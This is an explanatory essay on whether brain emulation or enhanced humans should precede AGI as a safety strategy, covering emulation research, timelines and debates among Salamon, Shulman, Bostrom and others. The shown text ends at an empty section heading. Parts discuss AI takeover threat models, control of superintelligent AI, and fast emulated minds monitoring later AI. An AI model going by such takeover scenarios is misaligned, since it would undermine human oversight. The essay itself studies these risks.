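# Brain emulation or enhanced humans before AGI as a strategy for AI safety

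## What is being proposed, and how close are the technologies?

Some people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be dangerous have proposed that humanity should first develop greater intelligence that starts from human beings. AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, although writers differ on exactly what qualifies. The proposal has two versions. Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Human intelligence augmentation means making living or future people substantially better at thinking, for instance by selecting embryos, editing genes, connecting brains to computers or giving drugs. Proponents hope that the emulated or enhanced people would manage the arrival of AGI better than people can today.

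The proposal is a case of differential technological development, a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Even if people can't stop a technology permanently, they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones. Here the dangerous technology is de novo AI, which engineers build without copying a brain, as they do today's language models.

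Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon explored the idea around 2010 at the Singularity Institute, a research group in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom considered it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Since 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, has called for a halt to AI development during which scientists would work on augmenting adults.

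Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. De novo AI is likely to go badly if people as they are now have to make it safe.
2. Emulations or enhanced people would do better.
3. Humanity can get them first.
4. Trying to get them first does not make matters worse, for example by handing useful discoveries to AI developers.

The argument needs all four, so someone can be very worried about AI and still reject it because the timing looks hopeless. In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours similarly considers the work potentially very valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other forms of AI, provided that the research makes it "substantially more likely" that emulation comes first. This test doesn't require certainty, which is probably fairer, since a long shot can be worth funding when the stakes are high enough. But the odds still have to be better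 than negligible, and they depend on what it takes to build an emulation and how much of that anyone can do.

### How an emulation would be made

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the first detailed roadmap. It distinguishes a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of those results at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

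Sandberg and Bostrom also hypothesize that a brain could be emulated without understanding how it produces intelligence. A complete inventory of its parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough. If they are right, emulation is largely a matter of measurement and could succeed even if the big questions of neuroscience remain unanswered.

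To measure a dead brain, technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. The images have to be sharp enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue up to about twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the necessary detail. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins that electron microscopy mostly misses. These proteins help determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires.

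Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron through the stack, producing a wiring diagram called a connectome. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. According to Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces the human work roughly 80-fold, and the nonprofit E11 Bio labels neurons with protein "barcodes" so that each has its own colour. Schons expects proofreading to be nearly automatic within years.

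A connectome is a diagram, and to run it modellers also need equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Even one simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers. Researchers set them by recording neurons in living animals, and ideally by also switching neurons on and off to see what follows. Recording is the field's weakest area. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to catch single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm and roughly 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish, at speeds too slow to catch spikes. In mice the record is around a million neurons out of 70 million.

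They expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future, so they plan to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behavior, then apply that knowledge to scans of large brains. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and Schons himself calls it speculative. The rules of learning are also hard to work out, because scanning at synaptic resolution destroys the tissue, so the same synapse can't be scanned before and after learning.

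Finally, the modellers run the model in a simulated or robotic body. The surroundings stimulate the model's sensory neurons, its motor neurons move the body, and the movement changes what it senses next. The modellers then compare the model's behaviour with the real animal's to find where the model is wrong.

### What exists in 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but no one has yet emulated the worm. The most complete attempt that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons in fine detail inside a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl toward an attractive chemical. No worm model includes neuropeptides, the signalling molecules that spread beyond synapses. This omission is serious because when researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, signals often travelled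 differently from what the anatomy predicts.

Critics take these four decades as a sign that emulation does not work. Schons replies that the worm is hard to measure because its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second and no current algorithm can track all its contortions. This explains why the data are missing but does not show that they would be enough for emulation.

Fruit flies provide better evidence. Researchers have proofread connectomes for a female brain and for a male's entire central nervous system. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a model of more than 127,000 simplified neurons and fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91 percent of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits held up in experiments. The company Eon Systems then connected this model to a simulated body,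 creating a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. But according to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the engineers supplied much of the control. They chose by hand how strongly a few of the brain's output neurons steer the body, and they used controllers trained to imitate real flies for the walking. Visual input barely affected behavior, and the simulation largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

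*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and connected it to a simulated body without training any part of it. One fixed rule converted odors and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and another converted the firing of leg motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odor sources placed behind obstacles. It reached only 18 percent when the researchers shuffled the connections while keeping each neuron's number of connections, and 2 percent when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off. The fly's success therefore depended on the measured wiring. This is harder to establish for a controller that learns, such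 as the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), because training can make up for what the wiring lacks.

Wiring alone gets a fly to its food, but the failures that Minnick and colleagues found show that it leaves out things an emulation would need. Of 15 pathways whose role in the living animal is known, seven passed every criterion the team had written down beforehand. The escape circuit could not trigger its muscle neuron until the team manually added an electrical connection that the connectome does not record. Any odor activated 68 percent of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. Adding a rule that weakens certain synapses made the fly learn to avoid an odor, but the learning became specific to that odor only after the team cut one class of synapse to 15 percent of its measured strength.

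The data to fill such gaps are starting to appear. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announced both the fly map and a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. Schons regards this kind of matched data as the gold standard.

No complete mouse connectome exists. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons, of which proofreaders have finished only a small fraction. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a whole mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, but Schons sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 Wellcome Trust study had estimated up to 17 years and $7 billion or more for proofreading alone.

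The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, so the result demonstrates computing capacity but provides very little evidence about emulation.

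### When emulation and AGI might arrive

Anders Sandberg made an early attempt to put dates on all this. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 random scenarios. Each drew a level of detail for the model, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for the price of computing, and dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience. Emulation arrives when the slowest ingredient does:

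*T*(emulation) = max[*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)]

Assuming emulation arrives at all, the model gave a 50 percent chance that it would do so before 2064. Half of the scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent fell before 2040. Sandberg warned that the output largely repackaged his own guesses, one of which now looks dated. Hardware was the last ingredient to arrive in 56 percent of his scenarios, but Schons now considers biological data the main obstacle. Sandberg's 2023 keynote at a Foresight Institute workshop on emulation had a title ending in "Too Little, Too Late?" (Foresight Institute, *2023 WBE Workshop Report*, 2023).

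Schons thinks a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could come in three to eight years, with an investment of around $100 million. If that succeeds, he puts a first convincing mouse emulation at about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human one at tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse taking ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. The human budget also seems to assume that prices keep falling, since he calculates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at present equipment prices.

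Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from the data of many individuals. His dates do not cover copies of specific people with their memories and character, so an AI safety plan that relies on copying people whose judgment others already trust would take longer.

More money might bring the dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so nobody has tested what a large programme could do. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done.

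AGI looks much closer. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published measurements of AI "time horizons" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. On METR's largely software tasks, it was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set, and METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Two more years at that pace would multiply the figure a hundredfold, to more than a year of human work. Software tasks are only part of what people do, so the trend measures how fast AI is improving at those tasks and does not by itself give a date for AGI.

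Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested a demanding test: whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can. Legg provisionally gives it a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to a Digg report of November 2026. Both men have a stake in AGI coming soon and may be too confident. Still, AGI would have to arrive about two decades later than they forecast for even Schons's optimistic date to come first.

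Using AI to speed up neuroscience would do little to help emulation arrive first, because an AI able to compress twenty years of laboratory work into two or three might well be the system that emulations were supposed to precede. The claim that emulation can come first therefore now depends on somebody holding AI back. In his version of the plan, Yudkowsky openly accepts this condition and calls for an enforced international moratorium on developing more capable AI.

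## Would AI be safer if emulations came first?

Even if emulations arrived first, because a moratorium held or the forecasts for AGI were badly wrong, somebody would still want to build de novo AI, and it would still be dangerous. So the strategy works only if emulations would be better than people at building it safely or at deciding not to build it.

In a talk on 4 August 2011, Anna Salamon argued that AI would probably be safer if emulations came first. She was speaking at AGI-11, a conference for researchers working toward AGI that Google hosted in Mountain View, California. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists the talk in a workshop session on the ethics of advanced AGI. MIRI (2014), which released the transcript, credits the work jointly to Salamon and Carl Shulman. They use "AGI" to mean only de novo AI, because an emulated person could also do whatever a person can and would otherwise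 count as AGI.

### The case for emulations

The argument starts with the worry that a powerful AI could have almost any goals, and that most ways of reshaping the world to achieve them would kill everyone. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon compared designing an AI that would leave human arrangements in place to threading a needle. An emulation avoids much of this difficulty because it would keep the goals of the person it copies, and most people want humanity to survive. Wanting humanity to survive is a low bar, and Salamon showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder of what else human values include.

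People also know far more about human psychology than about an AI that doesn't exist yet, so they could prepare for emulations. Salamon's abstract for the conference, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, suggests choosing candidates for emulation in advance and using mechanism design to set up institutions for them. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which people pursuing their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. Once emulations existed, their operators could test how a copy behaves in one situation, restart it from a saved file, test it in a different one, and then give it a narrow job that suits what they have learned. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and acknowledges that moral objections might rule it out.

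All of this works best with copies of known people. If the first emulations are generic, as Schons expects, operators will have no candidate to choose and no past life from which to judge an emulation's character. They could still test it, but they would start with much less information than Salamon had in mind.

Emulations also run on computers, so their owners could copy them and, given enough hardware, speed them up. Salamon suggested that fast copies could monitor later, less humanlike AI, which might act too quickly for a biological supervisor to follow. Salamon also pointed out that they would have much more time to think for each unit of computing power. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a one-day computation would seem to last almost three years. Trial and error on big computers would therefore feel very slow, giving researchers more reason to work out the theory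 first. Bostrom suspects that brute-force methods produce less precise designs that are harder to control, so a shift toward theory could make the resulting AI safer.

Salamon illustrated the same point with Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months because faster computers make up for a lack of insight. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so from their point of view the minimum IQ would stop falling.

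Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AI, emulated researchers can design it faster, and she thought this stage would end either in AI or in a permanent stop to research. Emulation would be worth having first only if it made a good outcome more likely. She thought it probably did, as did the vast majority of workshop participants in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The participants were not a neutral sample, so the poll mainly shows how popular the idea was in that community.

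### What a lead would buy

In a race, a developer who fears that a rival will overtake it has a reason to skip safety work. Salamon's answer was that emulation could stretch a modest lead enormously. She took the nuclear bomb as her example, where the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leading project reached emulation four years before its rivals, and had the hardware to run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, then:

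subjective lead = calendar lead × speed = 4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

Bostrom gives a more extreme version in *Superintelligence*, where a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed amounts to 50,000 years. Nearly all the time gained in both examples comes from an assumed speedup. At the Fudan simulation's speed, 1/120 of natural speed, a four-year lead would amount to about twelve days.

With a four-year lead, a team running a thousand times faster would gain 4,000 years of thinking, but its experiments would not all speed up to match. An experiment that needs a day of computing would still take a day, so the team could run fewer than 1,500 in sequence before its rivals caught up. Bostrom expects reasoning to matter much more than trial and error for the control problem, which is how to get a superintelligent AI to do what its makers intend. If he is right, most of the lead is usable.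 But much of today's safety research consists of experiments on trained models, so equating the lead with 4,000 ordinary years of research would be misleading.

In 2012, a commenter on the web forum LessWrong pointed out that faster minds would help the people building dangerous AI as much as the people trying to make it safe. Participants in the discussion, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, agreed that "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is reliably good for humanity, is much harder to build than AI in general. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI would take ten more years of thought and safe AI would take twenty. If everyone's researchers run a thousand times faster, the waits shrink to about four and seven days, and dangerous AI still comes first. The commenter concluded that emulation would help only if safety researchers got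 hold of most of it before anyone else did, which looked no easier than solving the safety problem without emulations.

One answer in the discussion was that a race for emulation would at least be fairer. Safety researchers currently need a large advantage because their problem is harder, but in a race for emulation a small margin might be enough, since the winner could then multiply it. Another answer was that whoever dominated emulation would have no strong reason to rush to AI, even if they hadn't initially cared about safety: "What does it buy them that they don't already have?" They could spend subjective centuries thinking it over. The reply was "No strong reason but natural stupidity", with the suggestion that people develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

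The second answer seems better, but it changes what the strategy needs. A project one year ahead of a determined rival still has something to gain from racing, however fast its researchers think. It can safely wait only if nobody is about to catch up. Secrecy may not be enough to ensure this, because an emulation is a file that someone could steal. The leader would probably need a way to stop others from building AI, and a year before Salamon's talk, Shulman had described how emulations might provide one.

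### Loyal copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered what would happen if some emulations were willing to die for their copies. He used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Emulations that were willing to be deleted would be very profitable. An owner could save an emulation when it is most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. An owner could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist. Shulman didn't think a willingness to be deleted was especially exotic, since a soldier may already be willing to die for her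 country. He also noted that more than a third of the philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

Competition would then push employers to keep copying skilled emulations until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. At that point, even a small advantage in productivity would let one lineage undercut the others until they could no longer afford to run. A country could forbid the practice, but if economies doubled in size every few weeks, it might soon be unable to defend itself against a country that allowed it. Shulman also imagined a nuclear standoff in which striking first would destroy the enemy but kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would regard this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace the dead from saved files and might see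 the loss as routine.

This weakens the claim that emulations are a known quantity. Each copy might begin with recognizably human values, but the minds that competed best would come to make up the population. Shulman feared that this population could end up with values that earlier humans and emulations would find worthless.

Yet he also thought superorganisms could prevent that outcome. A government could staff its police and inspectorates with copies of one trusted person and replace each copy before its views drifted. Two hostile states could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side, allow them to send only short public messages, and regularly restore them to an earlier saved state so that they carried no secrets home. Such inspectors could enforce a treaty against dangerous technology, presumably including AI, which would give the leader the security it needs to wait,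 but they could also enforce a permanent dictatorship. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would reduce the danger from unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a single world power with bad values, and that the best hope was to select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations very carefully.

Careful selection takes time, however, and a cautious developer could lose its lead to a reckless one. Shulman (2012) asked in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* whether cruder emulations, working under human supervision, could shorten the wait enough to prevent this.

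### One transition or two

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulation over de novo AI and found reasons to doubt each.

Emulations should be easier to understand, because we have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. Bostrom accepted that this sounds plausible for an unmodified copy. But that experience is little help in predicting how the copy would respond to changes meant to make it smarter, and Salamon herself had warned that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". Bostrom added that careful engineers might design an AI to be understandable from the start. This last point looks weaker than it did in 2014, because developers train today's language models without designing their inner workings and can explain only some of how they work.

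Emulations should also have human motives. But copying a person's motives may require a very accurate emulation, and *Superintelligence 27*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that it might require more accuracy than making an emulation that is economically useful. If so, companies could be renting out emulated workers before anyone could copy human motives faithfully. Even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave differently once it was far more intelligent than anyone else and had a chance to take over the world. Bostrom thought emulations would at least be unlikely to care only about something like paperclips, but whether that is reassuring, he suggested, depends on the reader's view of human nature.

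The remaining advantage is a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. Emulations would use computing power less efficiently than AI could, so they might have less spare hardware to expand into. They might also surpass people only in speed and numbers. Bostrom was not convinced, and *Superintelligence 27* points out that emulation could also advance abruptly. Current knowledge of the field supports these doubts. If biological data are the last requirement to be met, as Schons expects, plenty of computers will already exist when the first emulation works, and its owners could copy it onto as many as they can afford. Even a slow takeoff would have a drawback, because it would give rivals time to catch up and make the competition Shulman feared more likely.

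Bostrom's main objection applies even if emulations are safer than AI. If emulations come first, humanity has to survive two transitions, the arrival of emulations and the later arrival of superhuman de novo AI. Humanity would face only one dangerous transition if AI came first, because mature AI would make emulation obsolete except as a way to preserve individual minds. AI would eventually be the stronger technology even if emulations came first. For example, AI programs could pass skills directly to one another, while emulations would have to explain things in words.

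If *p*₁ is the chance that the emulation transition ends in catastrophe, and *p*₂ is the chance that the AI transition does so given that humanity survived the first, then:

total risk with emulation first = *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂

Emulation first is safer when this total is lower than *p*, the risk of going straight to AI, or equivalently when *p*₂ < (*p* − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁). The table gives this limit on *p*₂ for an emulation transition with an illustrative 10 percent risk.

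| Risk if AI comes first | Emulation first is safer if the later AI transition has a risk below |
|---|---|
| 10% | impossible (at best a tie) |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 78% |

Someone who puts the risk of AI at 20 percent needs emulations to cut it almost in half to break even, while someone who puts it at 80 percent needs hardly any improvement. The strategy therefore appeals mostly to people who are very pessimistic about AI, and two people who agree about everything emulations would do can still disagree about whether they should come first.

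Bostrom expected the second transition, from emulations to AI, to be milder than a direct transition to AI. Emulations would be fast and numerous, so the gap between AI and the minds trying to control it would be narrower, although he gave this little weight because the gap could still be wide. Emulations of unusually able people would bring some of the same benefits as enhanced humans. The leading project could also spend thousands of subjective years studying the control problem, and if it became powerful enough to rule out competitors, it could take as long as it liked.

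This last benefit depends on how the first transition goes, so *p*₁ and *p*₂ can't really be estimated separately. A cautious group with a secure lead might make the later arrival of AI much safer, but many competing emulation companies might make it more dangerous than it would be today, because they would have the same incentives to race and much faster researchers. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably lower the risk of the AI transition, but that the total risk remained very unclear.

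Bostrom thought promoting emulation looked most attractive to someone who is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem and wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. That person would also not be too worried about the second transition, from emulation to AI, about a world of many competing powers, or about the research producing brain-inspired AI instead. Bostrom considered emulation at least 15 or 20 years away because it needs so much preparatory work, so speeding it up could make a difference only if AI was also slow to arrive.

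He also required that the two technologies arrive close together. Extra funding changes which comes first only if AI would otherwise arrive first by a small margin. In 2014 it was reasonable to think the margin might be small, but funding alone seems unlikely to close today's gap of about two decades.

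## Would working on emulation help, or bring dangerous AI sooner?

Someone can believe that the world would be safer if emulations came first and still think that speeding up emulation research is a mistake. Shulman drew this distinction in an early LessWrong comment. Researchers at the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed at the time that emulation before de novo AI would probably be better, although Shulman warned that further analysis might overturn this view. He thought it "much less clear" that accelerating emulation was the best use of extra effort.

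Part of his doubt was about timing: the theory behind safe AI might take so long to develop that it should get the effort first, or institutions for governing emulations might need decades to gain political influence. He also asked which technology would give more warning. Many other people will work on a danger that is easy to see coming, so those who plan unusually far ahead may achieve more by preparing for one that arrives with little notice. Another worry was that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might produce powerful AI well before anyone emulated a person. Shulman credited this worry to Shane Legg among others, and it is the one later critics developed furthest.

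### How emulation research could help AI developers

Emulation and neuromorphic AI are an example of technology coupling, where work on one technology also brings another closer. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's working principles without copying any person. In 2014 Bostrom predicted that emulation research would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

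Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe kind. Eth (2017) explains why in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. A neuromorphic system would inherit the brain's messiness, making it harder to give the system chosen goals, without inheriting the compassion and other values that come with copying a person. In Eth's J-shaped curve, expected safety falls as a system becomes more brainlike, then climbs steeply as the system approaches a faithful copy. He places a simulation of a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and emulation. This is a concern for current plans, since Schons expects the first emulations to be generic. But today's language models are messy too, so the least brainlike systems may be less safe than they seemed in 2017.

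Both technologies need fast computers and a lot of neuroscience. According to Eth, emulation requires more knowledge of details and neuromorphic AI more understanding of concepts, and emulation probably needs more computing power because it has to simulate so many of those details. He favors speeding up emulation only if this makes neuromorphic AI no more likely to come first. That is a stricter condition than the arithmetic requires. If a research programme takes some of de novo AI's chance of arriving first and divides it between the other two, it reduces the overall risk when:

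extra chance of emulation first × (risk of de novo AI − risk of emulation) > extra chance of neuromorphic AI first × (risk of neuromorphic AI − risk of de novo AI)

Suppose, for illustration, that emulation is 20 percentage points safer than de novo AI, even counting the risk of the later transition to AI, and that neuromorphic AI is 10 points more dangerous. The programme could then add up to two points to the chance of neuromorphic AI for every point it adds to the chance of emulation without increasing the overall risk. If Bostrom is right about the order of the discoveries, the actual ratio could easily be worse than two to one. He suggested that it might be better to promote de novo AI to avoid neuromorphic AI.

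One way to advance emulation without also speeding up neuromorphic AI would be to find a tool that only emulation needs. Eth proposes nanoscale neural probes, which would record inside a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them. But he also expects them to help neuroscientists work out how neural circuits function, which is what neuromorphic AI developers most need to know. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to avoid needing such recordings in people by learning the rules they need from small animals. So it isn't clear that the probes would favor emulation over neuromorphic AI.

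### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on the question after its 2011 Singularity Summit. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, published a report on the workshop in 2012. The organizers collected and combined estimates from the participating experts, who put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if de novo AI came first, whether or not its designers had tried to make it friendly.

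Nevertheless, they tentatively advised against accelerating emulation, mainly because they thought work on it would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. They also expected neuromorphic AI to precede emulation. A LessWrong reader objected that a good model of a neuron gets you about as far toward neuromorphic AI as a transistor gets you toward ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, that the brain shows how to connect them, and that researchers could probably simulate its simpler subsystems long before the whole brain.

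The result deserves limited weight. The report acknowledged "many shortcomings" in the elicitation's design, and a commenter noticed that none of the participants seemed to be an academic neuroscientist. That may have mattered, since Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute reported that the people who knew most about neurobiology generally thought it hard to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation, while those who knew least thought it easiest. The institute leaned weakly toward emulation at the time. In May 2014 its project manager, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, described a widespread consensus there for slowing all AI and said that emulations might be less safe than AI built on mathematical principles.

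### The danger of partial success

In 2026 a critic on LessWrong made a much more detailed case that emulation research is harmful by default. The critic agrees that a true emulation would be valuable enough to justify considerable risk, because it could make itself more intelligent and perhaps prevent AI from killing everyone. The critic's objection is to what researchers would have to build before they could make one.

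A partial brain emulation is a working copy of some part or aspect of the brain, or the knowledge needed to make one. It need not speak or think, so an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. The critic expects many partial emulations to come before a whole one because some parts of the brain are far easier to reach, record or understand than others. AI developers are well placed to use whatever becomes available, and they can make up for missing pieces by training. They only need something that works, while a whole emulation has to accurately reproduce nearly everything that makes a person humane. On this view, solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem makes matters worse, and a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

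Emulation researchers might also fill the gaps by training, adjusting unknown parts of the model until it behaves properly. This would weaken the case for trusting the result. A model could pass for human for 30 seconds, then gradually behave less like a human as it learned by rules that no brain uses.

Leaving out the rules of learning would keep them from AI developers, but the critic thinks an emulation that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as today's language models. Another suggestion is to copy the brain without trying to understand it, but researchers would still have to test their methods on small pieces, and a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a chunk of cortex.

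The critic doubts that a single well-funded project could solve this by keeping its discoveries secret until it had a complete emulation, because a project so large and long would probably leak. People change jobs, and rivals learn where to look just from hearing that a method works.

The critic allows for exceptions. A model of the brain's electrical activity alone might be easy and useful, and partial emulations might be harder to exploit than the critic assumes. A crash programme could also make sense if somebody else had already discovered the dangerous algorithms but had not yet built an AI with them. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, is trying to find the brain's "core algorithm". If it succeeded, an emulation project would reveal little that was new.

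Another possible exception is connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that some of this work would be very good for safety. In his reply to the 2026 post, he agreed that a generic emulation project would probably do harm, but he wanted to judge each kind of research by who would learn what from it.

Byrnes thinks of the cortex as one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. AI developers could use that algorithm, but he doubts that a whole-brain map would reveal much more about it. Researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A map is also a snapshot, which may show what an animal has learned but shows little about how it learns.

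Byrnes describes the circuits behind innate drives as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers characterize about ten groups a year in detail, so the whole set would take centuries at that pace. A wiring map could show which groups to study first. Byrnes hopes that understanding these circuits would explain where human kindness comes from, and so help with alignment, the problem of making AI pursue good goals. That understanding would be of little use to someone who only wanted to build a more capable AI.

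The critic was not persuaded, arguing that a whole-brain map would include the cortex and that publishing it would probably make partial emulations easier. The critic added that safety researchers had accepted small accelerations of AI before in return for promised safety gains, often with bad results. Byrnes answered that this history is a reason for suspicion, but that people still have to evaluate each project. They disagree partly because the critic mainly wants to delay AGI, while Byrnes doubts anyone can delay it indefinitely and so puts more value on solving alignment.

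Byrnes makes a good case for mapping the drive circuits, but it is not really a case for building emulations before AGI. He would use the map to make a different kind of AI safe, and he imagines a bare-bones human connectome around 2040 or 2050, which is too late if current AGI forecasts are right.

### What an emulation would cost

Damon Binder's 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations would be useful enough to justify the effort. Binder estimates that running one emulation at human speed would require the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

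Most of the chips are needed for their memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and Binder estimates that describing their current state takes three to five petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so three petabytes would fill 37,500 of them. Without some way of compressing the data, the cost would be at or above the top of Binder's range, so most of that range seems to depend on compression.

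Speed is limited too, and Binder puts the limit at about five times human speed with present connections between chips. The simulation has to update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. The calculations for the neurons take about 11 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, each step has to fit into 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculations alone take.

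This changes the value of a lead enormously. Salamon's four-year example assumed a thousandfold speedup, and Eth used a similar figure from the economist Robin Hanson. At Binder's limit:

subjective lead = 4 years × 5 = 20 years

More copies would help. Binder calculates that 1 percent of the AI chips he expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. Running them for the four-year lead would cost roughly $70 billion and give them 1,000 subjective years in total, as many as 250 ordinary people would live in that time. By his comparison, an hour of an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's.

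Better software or purpose-built chips could change these figures. Engineers might also train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, but Binder doubts that the imitation would stay faithful over months or years. It would also raise the same question about human values as filling gaps by training. He is not confident about the full emulation either, because small chemical changes can alter how people learn and feel, so errors in the model's learning rules might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

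Emulation would also come late. Binder thinks a human emulation would take at least about a year even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the research. Nerve cells grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, researchers would have to test the method on mice, and preparing and scanning a human brain would take months more. Before AGI, it would be hard to speed up the research with more money because the field is so small. He expects basically no benefit if AGI is less than five years away.

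### How much $100 million would buy

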